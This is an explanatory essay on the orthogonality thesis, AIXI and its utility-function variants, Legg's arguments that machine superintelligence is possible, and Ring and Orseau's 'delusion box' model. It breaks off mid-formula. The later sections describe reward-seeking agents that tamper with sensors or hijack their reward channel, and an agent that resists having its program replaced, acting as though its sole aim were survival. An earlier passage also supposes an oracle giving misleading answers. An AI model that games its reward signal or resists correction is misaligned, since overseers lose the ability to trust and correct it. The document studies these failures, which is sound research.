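Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues directly for the thesis that any goal can go with high intelligence, and cites Danaher's post among the criticisms that made it worth defending. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent might want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient, and it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent.

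One of Armstrong's examples uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic has a "Gödel statement" that is true but that the system cannot prove. In it, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. That version could not prove the statement either, so becoming more intelligent would not help.

Armstrong excludes all goals of this kind, along with goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up. He allows impossible goals, since an agent can try to disprove a basic rule of logic even though it will fail. His test for having a goal is informal. If a machine ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, he counts making ice cream among its goals.

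It is always possible to make an agent less efficient, so Armstrong only needs to argue for agents at the top of the intelligence scale. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from the excluded ones. "Can exist" may mean that such an agent is possible in theory, or that people could build it. Armstrong offers direct evidence for the first, and says that his arguments make the second more likely but do not prove it.

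### From reward signals to utility functions

In his argument about theoretical agents, Armstrong says that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it. If the goal is to make paperclips, a counter at the end of the production line could send one unit of reward for each clip. He describes AIXI as more successful than any other agent at maximising such a signal, whatever the signal rewards.

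AIXI is best only on average, but it can work with any computable reward rule. Genewein and colleagues explain that it treats all computable dynamics and reward functions as hypotheses about the world, so it can learn what earns reward without a redesign. Hutter shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* how to restate several standard classes of AI problem as tasks for AIXI.

Because AIXI is incomputable, Armstrong also mentions two related designs that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl is a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own program when it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Both would need enormous computing resources. Armstrong adds an imaginary supercomputer outside the universe, which predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside it. He concludes that the thesis seems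 true in this extreme theoretical case.

Armstrong had put the point differently in a 2012 draft, posted on the forum LessWrong under the same title, *General purpose intelligence*. He wrote that AIXI and its relatives work for any utility function plugged into them, which makes the thesis "trivially true" in the extreme case. A reader objected that AIXI maximises only a reward that arrives through its senses. AIXI considers every computable theory of its environment, and these theories may describe the environment in completely different terms, so a utility function defined over paperclips would have nothing definite to refer to in many of them. Armstrong thanked the reader and said he would see what he could rescue. The published paper discusses measurable goals and reward signals.

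The new wording is more accurate, but it weakens the argument. Suppose an engineer connects AIXI to the paperclip counter, and later to a machine that counts grains of sand. The task changes, but AIXI is still the same agent with the same policy, and its goal is reward in both cases. It might even prefer tampering with the counter to making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis requires agents with different final goals, so each one needs its own utility function. The reader who objected to the draft allowed that AIXI could maximise other functions of its sense data, which is enough to produce a large family of such agents.

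### AIXI with a replaceable goal

Hibbard had already described this family in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent assigns a prior probability to each program that might be producing its observations, and its utility function gives every history a value between 0 and 1. AIXI is the special case in which the prior halves with each extra bit of program length and the utility comes from reward. Alex Mennen's forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) makes a related proposal to replace the sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. Cole Wyeth and Hutter work out the mathematics for a general class of utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

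Let u be a function that assigns a number to every history, and let V_u(μ,π) be the expected value of u when the agent π interacts with the environment μ. The mixture ξ gives each environment the same weight as before, so

V_u(ξ,π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_u(μ,π)

The ideal agent for the goal u is the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

π_u = argmax V_u(ξ,π), taken over all policies π

If u adds up rewards, π_u is AIXI. If u counts how often the agent says "two" in the coin game, π_u is an ideal version of the player who loves saying "two". The weights on environments, the updating by Bayes' rule, and the search through possible futures are the same for every u.

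For example, in a variant of the two-button game, one button lights a lamp and the other does nothing. Each arrangement has weight 1/2, and the agent presses twice. After the first press, every agent knows which button works, whatever its goal. The table gives the best policy for four utility functions.

| What the agent values | Best policy | Expected utility (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with the lamp lit | Press A; stay if the lamp lights, otherwise switch | 0.75 |
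| Share of rounds with the lamp dark | Press A; switch if the lamp lights, otherwise stay | 0.75 |
| Share of presses on A | Press A twice | 1 |
| The lamp lighting exactly once | Press A, then B | 1 |

If the lamp were the reward, a measure like Υ would give these agents different scores, as in the earlier game. Yet all four make the same predictions, and none makes a mistake in planning. The argument for orthogonality therefore uses AIXI's method of predicting and planning as its standard of intelligence, not the Υ score. This standard also distinguishes the agent that presses A from a brick resting on the button. In a longer game where A jams until someone presses B, the agent would learn to press B, while the brick would stay where it was.

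Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists whenever u is continuous. There are finitely many actions and observations, so there are finitely many ways to play the first n rounds. When n is large enough, later events hardly affect a continuous u, so one of those ways is very nearly the best. The error shrinks as n grows, and a property called compactness guarantees that some policy has no error. If a program can calculate u to any desired accuracy from a finite part of each history, then u is automatically continuous and bounded, so the construction covers every goal computable in this sense.

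The goal must also assign a value to histories that end early. Some programs in the mixture stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If there is no reward after the history ends, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the end as ignorance about what happens next and assuming the worst. The lowest possible reward here is 1 per round, which raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3. Two agents with identical predictions can therefore choose different actions if they value ended histories differently.

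### How much the construction proves

The construction proves that an ideal optimiser exists mathematically for every computable utility function u over histories. A perfect chess strategy exists in the same sense, although nobody knows what it is and perhaps no physical machine could ever play it. AIXI remains uncomputable when the reward is replaced with another u. The replacement also does not give the agent goals about the world, since u depends only on the agent's actions and observations.

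The model also leaves out situations in which others respond directly to an agent's goal, because each environment μ reacts only to the agent's actions. In the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter mention cases where other agents' behaviour depends on what an agent wants, so the agent might gain by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples that depend on the agent's surroundings. These count against the claim that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence in every environment, but not against the weaker claim that each pairing of the two is possible in some environment.

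Even a proof that engineers could build such an agent would be little evidence that they will. People could build cars with square wheels, but almost all cars have round ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, argues that readers of Bostrom and Armstrong often confuse possibility with likelihood. In a poll of forum users on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have influenced them. These samples are tiny, but the confusion matters because nearly all developers want their machines to be compatible with human life. If they turn out to be good at achieving this, high machine intelligence could usually go with benign goals even though every other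 pairing remained possible.

Armstrong had made a similar concession in his 2012 draft. He expected the thesis to narrow as researchers learned how the first AIs would work and what their designers wanted. He thought that by the time someone was about to build one, the likely outcome would be an AI with particular goals, either the ones its designers intended or ones caused by specific errors. In the published paper, he says the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

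### An impossible designer

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to try to get from ideal agents to physically possible ones. A super-agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, has to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. It would choose the possible design that is most effective at achieving G. Armstrong argues that if the super-agent could succeed, then an intelligent agent with goal G could exist, even though the super-agent itself is impossible.

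Armstrong's argument depends on whether the super-agent could succeed, and the super-agent can only find the best agent that physics allows. If no physical machine could pursue G with more than modest skill, the super-agent would produce a modestly skilled machine, and nothing in the thought experiment rules this out. The argument therefore does not prove that the intelligent agent is physically possible. It does show that someone who denies this would have to believe that even the super-agent could not build one.

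According to Armstrong, someone who denies that any goal can go with high intelligence must hold that, for some goal G, no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world. It would follow that a being with arbitrarily great intelligence and resources could not design one, and neither could a strongly motivated human society with a million years, vast resources and extensive knowledge of AI. It would also follow that no human or alien society that badly wanted to achieve G could do so, because Armstrong counts a society as an algorithm too. Nor would reinforcement learning or evolution be able to produce an efficient agent with that goal.

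Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong but acknowledges that they all follow from the first, so a denier with a good reason to accept the first has no extra reason to worry about the others. The others are useful because some are easier to compare with experience, especially the claim about human societies, which Armstrong says goes against everything we know about human nature.

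People work hard at things they don't care about. Armstrong imagines a powerful, truthful being that offers a society great rewards for designing an algorithm with goal G and threatens to destroy everyone if they fail. If the being demanded paperclips instead, engineers would know how to begin and could plan mines, factories and transport as well as they do now. But this society would want paperclips only as a means to survival, so its success would show that skilled planning for paperclips is possible, not that a skilled planner could want them for their own sake.

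Armstrong also has some evidence about final goals. He notes that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humanitarian, such as Darwin, to the murderous, such as Ted Kaczynski. People in general have included saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. This is good evidence that intelligent humans can have different aims. It is weaker evidence about goals that no human has had. Human brains are so alike that Bostrom describes even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours in the space of possible minds.

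### The oracle argument

For machines more intelligent than humans, Armstrong proposes combining an oracle with a human-level AI that has some goal G. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a certain policy would lead to. The human-level AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to and chooses the one that best achieves G. The combination is a superintelligent system with goal G. If such a system were impossible, either the oracle or the human-level AI with that goal would have to be impossible too. Armstrong argues separately that human-level AIs could have a very wide range of goals, so he concludes that anyone who denies that the combined system is possible must also deny that oracles are possible.

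Asking about one plan at a time would quickly become impractical. A plan with only 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion versions, and asking about them all at one question a second would take 34 years. The AI would do better to ask which plan would produce the most paperclips. To answer, the oracle would have to search for good ways of making paperclips, even though making them was not its goal. The human-level AI would then do little more than supply the goal and act on the answer.

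This supports Armstrong's wider point about planning. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its possible actions and choose among them. Someone who denies the thesis has to explain why only agents with certain goals could have this general skill, and why an agent would lose it if its goals changed.

A denier could still doubt that anyone can build an oracle. Perhaps the only practical way to create a superintelligence is to copy or evolve minds that already have their own goals, and machines that only answer questions never become very capable. A system with its own goals might also have reasons to give misleading answers. These doubts are about what engineers can achieve, which the mathematics of AIXI cannot settle. But they are not reasons to think that an agent with an unusual goal could not, in principle, plan skillfully.

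### From superintelligence to superoptimizer

The informal definition behind the Legg–Hutter measure has also entered the debate. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, worry that the word "intelligence" misleads people. Studies of popular opinion show that people associate intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and see it as less likely to go with dishonesty. People like intelligence, so they assume that intelligent beings have other good qualities too. Muehlhauser and Helm find the same tendency in the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may be more moral than humans and cited the fact that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. That correlation may depend on human brains and societies, so it may not hold for machines.

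They prefer to speak of "optimization power", meaning the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and say that Legg's informal definition of intelligence captures what they mean. They therefore call a "machine superintelligence" a "machine superoptimizer". Few people would expect a machine with that name to be modest or honest. If its goal were to maximise the number of paperclips, it would be very good at doing so, and nothing about its ability would make it stop.

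Muehlhauser and Helm call Legg's formula "only a preliminary step" because it measures performance on reinforcement learning problems, while they want a measure that includes goals about the world. Their own superoptimizer has a utility function over states of affairs. They also object that the formula treats agent and environment as separate, so it does not represent the agent's computation as a physical process that has limits and uses resources. The AIXI construction with a replaceable u does not resolve either objection.

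The change of name removes a bad reason for expecting intelligent machines to be good, but it does not show that a superoptimizer could exist for every goal. In the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter conclude from the orthogonality thesis that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so designers must put them there. This advice makes sense even for someone who doubts that every goal can go with high intelligence, as long as harmful ones can.

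### Is the result trivial?

Some critics complain that the argument assumes its conclusion. If a theory treats what an agent knows and what it wants as separate parts, then its wants can change while its knowledge stays the same. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the thesis to this assumption in classical decision theory, which represents knowledge and utility by independent variables. Danaher similarly called Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill in prediction and planning a "dubious definitional game".

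The charge is largely correct as a description of the AIXI construction. Proving that a best policy exists takes some work, but the construction allowed any choice of u from the start. Still, an obvious result can refute a sweeping claim, such as one Armstrong mentions from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must follow a principle that makes them respect one another's freedom and well-being. If "all agents" includes every possible maximiser of expected utility, then the agent that only wants to press A is a counterexample. A follower of Gewirth would have to say that this agent lacks something that real agency requires.

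Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Danaher suspects that no one with great skill in planning could be like this. If he is right, defining intelligence as planning skill would not protect the thesis from Parfit's example. The construction partly addresses this worry, because a utility function can ignore whatever happens on Tuesdays, and the ideal agent for that function plans perfectly.

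But Parfit's man is stranger than this, because he cares about his pain once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he would accept agony the next day to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he would give almost anything to undo the bargain. No single u over histories describes him, because he has one utility function on Tuesdays and another for the rest of the week, and his plans under the two conflict. The construction doesn't show whether such a man could be highly intelligent, which depends on whether intelligence requires consistent aims over time.

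Armstrong accepts that the thesis is trivially true of an AI whose designers give it an explicit utility function and program it to maximise that function, because they could substitute any other. But nobody can take out and replace a utility function that merely summarises an agent's behaviour. Humans and many possible AI designs, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, have no separate utility function, so the thesis needs an argument in their case.

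He finds it reasonable to suppose that if people could build a human-level AI, they could give it any goal that some human has had, for example by making a digital copy of that person's brain. They could then extend the range of goals through training, or by combining several agents into one.

One of Armstrong's combinations resembles a person acting at gunpoint. The AI contains a capable planner whose main goal is to survive, and a simple monitor that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the planner if there is none. The planner works towards G in order to survive, and Armstrong counts G as the goal of the whole system. This design can give a new goal to an agent that has no replaceable utility function. But it works only if the monitor can measure G and the planner doesn't find an easier way to satisfy the monitor, so it has the same weakness as a reward signal.

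*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are separable in real agents. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Pain and bitter tastes, for example, lead it to learn what is harmful or poisonous. Its knowledge therefore reflects its values. If someone replaced a deer's desire for food and safety with a desire to count sand, the deer would be bad at counting sand, because nothing in its life had prepared it for the task.

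This is good evidence that a finished agent would not be equally skilled if its goal were swapped. The orthogonality thesis, however, says only that for each goal there could be some intelligent agent that pursues it, not that the same agent could pursue every goal. An agent that wanted from the beginning to count sand could have learned about sand all along. To refute the thesis, one would have to show that learning directed by certain goals can never lead to high intelligence. A goal that gave an agent almost no reason to explore might be an example, unless the agent had enough foresight to see how knowledge would help. AIXI-like agents have that foresight by definition, but a physical agent would have to acquire it.

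## How is the measure used to argue that machine superintelligence is possible?

Universal intelligence puts people and machines on one scale, and AIXI, the agent at the top of that scale, is not human. This suggests an argument that machines could be more intelligent than people:

1. Intelligence can be defined without reference to humans.
2. On the resulting scale, an ideal agent has the highest possible score.
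3. Humans fall well short of that score.
4. Nothing known prevents a machine from scoring between humans and the ideal.

If all four premises are true, then as far as anyone knows a machine could be more intelligent than any human. The mathematics of Υ supplies the definition and the ideal agent. The claims that humans fall well short of that agent and that a machine could do better depend on facts about brains and computers, and Legg (2008) argues for them separately in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter.

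### A scale with room above people

If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, machines can be more intelligent than their creators. Chess programs beat the people who wrote them, and Legg notes that a computer can now play a provably perfect game of checkers. He also reports a common belief that machines could never be superior to their creators, because that would be a paradox. This belief would be more plausible if intelligence meant thinking like a person, since a machine can't think more like a person than a person does. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the orthogonality thesis relies on a different notion of intelligence, which matters for arguments that combine it with this one.

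Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI a "sound and complete mathematical model" of a super intelligent agent. But a maximum score doesn't prove that humans score below it. In noughts and crosses, for example, most adults already play a perfect strategy. Showing that humans score below the maximum therefore takes separate evidence, and nobody has computed Υ for a human. That would require the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can calculate, and a full description of how the person would behave in each one.

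Even without computing humans' score, one can still argue that it falls short. Suppose a game shows the player 200 random digits once and rewards the player for typing them back. Almost everyone would fail, but an agent identical to a person except for having a perfect memory would succeed. Some other environments reward correct recall for only the first hundred rounds, but their rules generally take longer to describe, so they have less weight. A better memory would therefore almost certainly raise the agent's score.

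It is harder to say whether humans fall *well* short. Υ can never exceed 1, and very complex environments have almost no weight, so an agent could vastly outperform every human in them and barely raise its score. A small difference in Υ might therefore correspond to a huge difference in the abilities people care about.

Genewein and colleagues mention that the measure could count only tasks of current or future human interest. This would make the comparison with people more informative, but they warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The human shortfall is easiest to see on familiar tasks, where it is less certain that AIXI ranks highest.

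### Brains and wires

Legg argues in his closing chapter that superintelligent machines are possible, using physics and biology without appealing to AIXI or Υ. An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts. A large supercomputer in 2008 could fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and use 10 megawatts, as much power as 400,000 brains. Brains could not evolve to that scale because animals have to carry them and supply them with energy.

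Brains also have slow parts. Legg compares axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, with the wires on a microchip of the time.

| | Axon | Microchip wire in 2008 | Legg's estimate of the wire's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | About 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | Up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
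| Signal frequency | A few hundred per second at most | 4 billion per second | 20 million times higher |

The table's figure of 300 million metres per second is too high, because that is the speed of light in a vacuum and signals in real wires are slower. Legg also grants that some people would dispute a direct comparison between a nerve impulse and an electrical pulse. But he concludes only that axons could be improved by at least a few orders of magnitude, so his argument would still hold if his figures were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

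Legg's other reasons are that even the most gifted savants memorise far less than a computer and calculate far more slowly, and that one machine could copy its knowledge to another without years of schooling. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy of an AI system can include its memories as well as its program, and that many copies can pool what they learn. They consider it unlikely that artificial intelligence would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems.

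Some people object that humans have a special ingredient that machines lack, perhaps consciousness or an unknown quantum effect. Legg calls this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things run on a force outside ordinary physics. He admits that nobody can rule out such an ingredient until someone builds an intelligent machine without it. He therefore concludes only that if the brain is essentially a machine, it is not the most intelligent machine possible.

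He finds this no stranger than the fact that machines can lift more, fly higher and see further than any animal. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each of those is a single ability, while general intelligence requires doing many different things well. An aircraft can fly higher than a sparrow, for example, but it can't land on a twig. The stronger argument is that evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull and power it with food, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best brain under those limits were also the best that physics allows.

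Outperforming one brain is a weak standard for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word for a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts given ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Legg's comparison with a single brain makes it plausible that machines could outperform a person, but doesn't show that they could outperform a whole field of research.

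### Speed and intelligence

Most of Legg's figures are about speed and size, which are not the same as intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

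A speed explosion does not require anyone to think better. Suppose that designers who live as programs inside a computer need two years of their own time to double its speed each time. By an outside clock, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the designers now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would in theory become infinite. In practice, physical limits on computation would stop the process long before then.

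Hutter imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants keep enlarging and improving it, and Genewein and colleagues describe what those inhabitants might see as the singularity approaches. If their whole world speeds up together, the only change they notice might be that the physical world outside seems to slow down. They need not have become better at solving any problem.

Υ treats this case the same way because it counts rounds of interaction and ignores how long each one takes. If an agent and its environment both run a thousand times faster, the agent's score stays the same. Speed can help when only the agent speeds up. A chess player who can think a thousand times longer before each move will usually choose better moves. But the benefit depends on how the player uses the time, and a player who chooses moves at random gains nothing.

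Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. It does on the Legg–Hutter measure, since Υ can't exceed 1. Computing speed could in theory grow without limit, but an agent's score can only approach AIXI's. An intelligence explosion, measured by Υ, would therefore have to slow down as it neared the maximum. We can't infer from this bound how far the maximum is above human intelligence.

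Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon propose an amendment in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They define intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, where optimisation power is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They divide by resources to keep intelligence separate from wealth. Someone who solves a problem by hiring a thousand assistants has achieved more than someone who fails at it alone, but is not necessarily cleverer.

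This change lowers AIXI's intelligence from the highest possible to zero, because AIXI has a finite score and needs infinite computation. It also weakens Legg's point about size. If power is the resource that matters, a machine that uses 400,000 times as much power as a brain would have to achieve more than 400,000 times as much to count as more intelligent. His point about better components still holds if they do the same work with fewer resources.

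The amended definition also needs a suitable scale for optimisation power. If Υ served as that scale, an agent that scored 0.2 with one unit of computation would be rated 0.2, while one that scored 0.8 with a thousand units would be rated only 0.0008. The agents rated most intelligent might then be tiny programs that achieve very little. Efficiency affects whether anyone can afford to build a capable machine, but raw ability is the better measure of whether a machine would outperform every human at every task, however much electricity it used.

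### From an ideal maximum to a machine someone can build

The measure has a maximum by definition, but that doesn't show that anyone can build an agent that gets near it. AIXI is incomputable, and its computable version, AIXItl, needs far too much computation. If programs may have up to l bits and run for t steps per decision, AIXItl has to consider about 2^l programs, so one decision takes roughly 2^l × t steps. At l = 300, about the length of 37 typed characters, one decision takes more than 10^90 steps, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

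Faster computers hardly help AIXItl, because each extra bit of program length doubles the computation it needs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, but this would allow programs only 33 bits longer, or about four characters.

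A cleverer approximation might do much better, but Legg's thesis shows that every computable agent has limits. He proves that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. For any computable predictor p, a program can run p and output the opposite of each bit it predicts. The resulting sequence is computable, and p gets every bit wrong.

That program is only slightly longer than p itself. If c is the length of the extra code, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore satisfy

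K(p) > n − c

Very general predictors must therefore be complicated. USI Faculty of Informatics' *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the announcement of Legg's thesis defence, concludes that simple but extremely powerful artificial intelligence algorithms are impossible. It adds that complex, powerful ones exist but that nobody can discover them, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular algorithm is that powerful. "Discover" is too strong, because engineers can build and test a machine without proving how general it is, just as brains evolved without any such proof.

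These results don't block the argument for superintelligence. If the brain is computable, every human predictor also has some sequence that defeats it, so the limits apply to people as well as machines and leave open which can get further. Legg also points out that many of the theoretical problems disappear with even a weak limit on how long the sequences take to compute. The sequence that defeats a predictor takes at least as long to compute as the predictor's own predictions, so such a limit can exclude it.

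Legg then considers how someone might build an intelligent machine. Researchers had tried to scale AIXI down in several ways, but none of these attempts had come close to its power. Another route is to simulate a brain. The human cortex has about 10^14 connections, each carrying up to about 100 signals a second, which suggests that a simulation would need roughly 10^16 operations a second. The fastest computer in 2008 managed 10^15. He admits that this estimate is crude, and that nobody will know how much computing power is needed until a simulation produces intelligence.

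Artificial evolution is a third possibility. Natural evolution selects for reproduction, with intelligence as a side effect, but artificial evolution could select for intelligence directly. Legg suggests basing the selection on Υ, by testing agents on trivial problems first and gradually adding harder ones. He does not know how well this would work.

Legg does not claim that any of these methods will succeed, only that "it is not obvious that they will all fail". This is enough to support the premise that there is no known obstacle to superintelligence, but it does not prove that superintelligence is possible, because an unknown obstacle might exist.

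Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains engines in general but doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern one. They see a possible link with current AI, because training a very large model to predict text can be viewed as a limited approximation to AIXI's method of prediction, and a system built around the model could add planning. This gives some reason to think that present methods could make considerable progress, but they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They also doubt that the theory has been the main driver of modern AI.

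### What the machine would want

None of Legg's reasons depends on a machine's goals. A faster wire can carry signals for any plan, and a larger memory is as useful for making paperclips as for curing diseases. Objecting that machines lack ambition, curiosity or concern for people therefore doesn't answer his argument that superintelligent machines are possible, because the argument is about what a machine could achieve if it tried.

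In the formal part of the argument, the agent with the highest Υ score is one that seeks reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* generalises AIXI to remove this restriction, but the generalised version is no more computable than the original, so the problem of building such an agent remains.

Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on an assumption about goals. A machine that could design a better machine would do so only if it had a reason to, or if the people who control it told it to. Many goals would give it a reason, since a more capable successor could help achieve them, but this argument is separate from the one about what machines can do.

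The argument that superintelligence is possible leaves the machine's goals open, so it doesn't show that such a machine would be safe. Legg doesn't give a simple yes or no on whether building one is wise. He thinks it could bring unprecedented wealth or some kind of nightmare, and sums up the danger in the phrase "power amplifies intention". He advises starting to prepare even if the chance of building one seems small, because ethical thinking usually lags behind technology, and by the time such machines seem likely, it will be too late to discuss the issues thoroughly.

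### Evidence from real systems

Legg wrote in 2008 that researchers liked to assure the public that the most intelligent computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. The case for superintelligence now rests mainly on the measured performance of real systems. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes the study of AI beyond human level as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research. Its list of recent achievements includes AI finding, validating and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

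Results like this are better evidence about machines that can be built than AIXI is, though they come from particular tasks rather than an average over all environments. The same report says current models still have trouble with robust planning, very long tasks and learning continually from experience. Legg thinks it is too early to say that anyone has built artificial general intelligence, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In September 2026 he stood by his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of a "minimal" version by 2028.

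## Is maximising reward the same as having an arbitrary goal?

AIXI's final goal is reward in every environment, so it seems to be a poor illustration of the thesis that final goals can vary independently of capability. Armstrong pairs each goal with a reward signal, which gives AIXI more ways to earn reward but doesn't change its final goal.

The objection would matter little if doing the task were the only way to earn the reward. A carpenter who loves the work and one who cares only about wages may build identical tables, but they will behave differently once they can get paid without building anything.

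Suppose an agent can run a machine that makes a paperclip in 60 per cent of time steps. A sensor counts the clips and sends the agent a reward of 1 for each, so running the machine gives an average reward of 0.6 per step. The agent can instead leave the machine idle and wave a card in front of the sensor, which then counts a clip and sends a reward of 1 at every step.

| What the agent does for 100 steps | Expected reward | Expected paperclips |
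|---|---|---|
| Runs the machine | 60 | 60 |
| Tampers with the sensor | 100 | 0 |

A reward maximiser uses the card to tamper with the sensor, while an agent that values the number of paperclips in its model of the factory runs the machine. Both agents understand the sensor equally well and plan without mistakes. Without the card, nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour.

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", because it eventually hijacks its reward. For the same reason, Muehlhauser and Helm leave reward learners out of their account of advanced AI.

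### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give a formal model of this kind of tampering. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. The box runs a program of the agent's choice on each observation before the agent receives it:

o = d(o′)

Here o′ is the observation that the environment produces, d is the agent's program, and o is what the agent observes. At each step the agent chooses d along with its ordinary action. At first d leaves everything unchanged, and the agent has to learn from experience that the box exists.

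Ring and Orseau compare four agents that predict and plan in the same way as AIXI but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward number in each observation | Sets the number to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Observations that count as reaching its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations directly |
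| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Histories that it had considered improbable | Avoids constant use |

For the reinforcement learner, let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be its average reward if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward is then 1. Leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

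P > 1/(2 − r)

In the factory r is 0.6, so the threshold is about 0.71. That figure is cautious, because honest work there earns only 0.6 whether or not the card trick works. If a failed attempt earns nothing, tampering is better once P exceeds 0.6.

The goal seeker may need much less convincing. The value it places on reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in three, the box is worth at least P × 2^(−3) and honest work at most 2^(−10), so it will use the box if P exceeds 1/128.

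The prediction seeker could program the box to show an endless row of zeros, which it would predict perfectly. The knowledge seeker instead wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and it would learn nothing about the more complicated world behind the box from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but do not claim to have fully proved them. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

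These four agents have different final goals and plan in the same way, which gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. But the goal seeker's behaviour shows that replacing reward with another utility function is not enough to make an agent care about the world. If its goal were "observe a full bin of paperclips", a picture of a full bin would satisfy it. Ring and Orseau point out that the goal seeker would also be worse off than the reinforcement learner in one respect. The reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, while the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to give up that information.

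Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement learner that has fixed its reward at 1 can now lose that reward only if something changes its program. They consider a simplified case in which the program can only be replaced by a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box's output to zero. In this case, they argue, the best reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. Its behaviour would then be the same whether an engineer had rewarded it for making paperclips or for counting sand.

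### Valuing the model instead of the observations

People often care about things they cannot currently observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He bases this on a mental model built from past observations. He doesn't want to deceive himself about the dogs, because that would make it harder to look after them.

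Hibbard proposes to compute an artificial agent's utility in the same two stages. The agent first finds the program that best explains its history h:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h|q) ρ(q)

Here ρ(q) is the prior probability of the program, which is higher for shorter programs, and P(h|q) is the probability that the program would produce the history. The agent then values what is going on inside that program:

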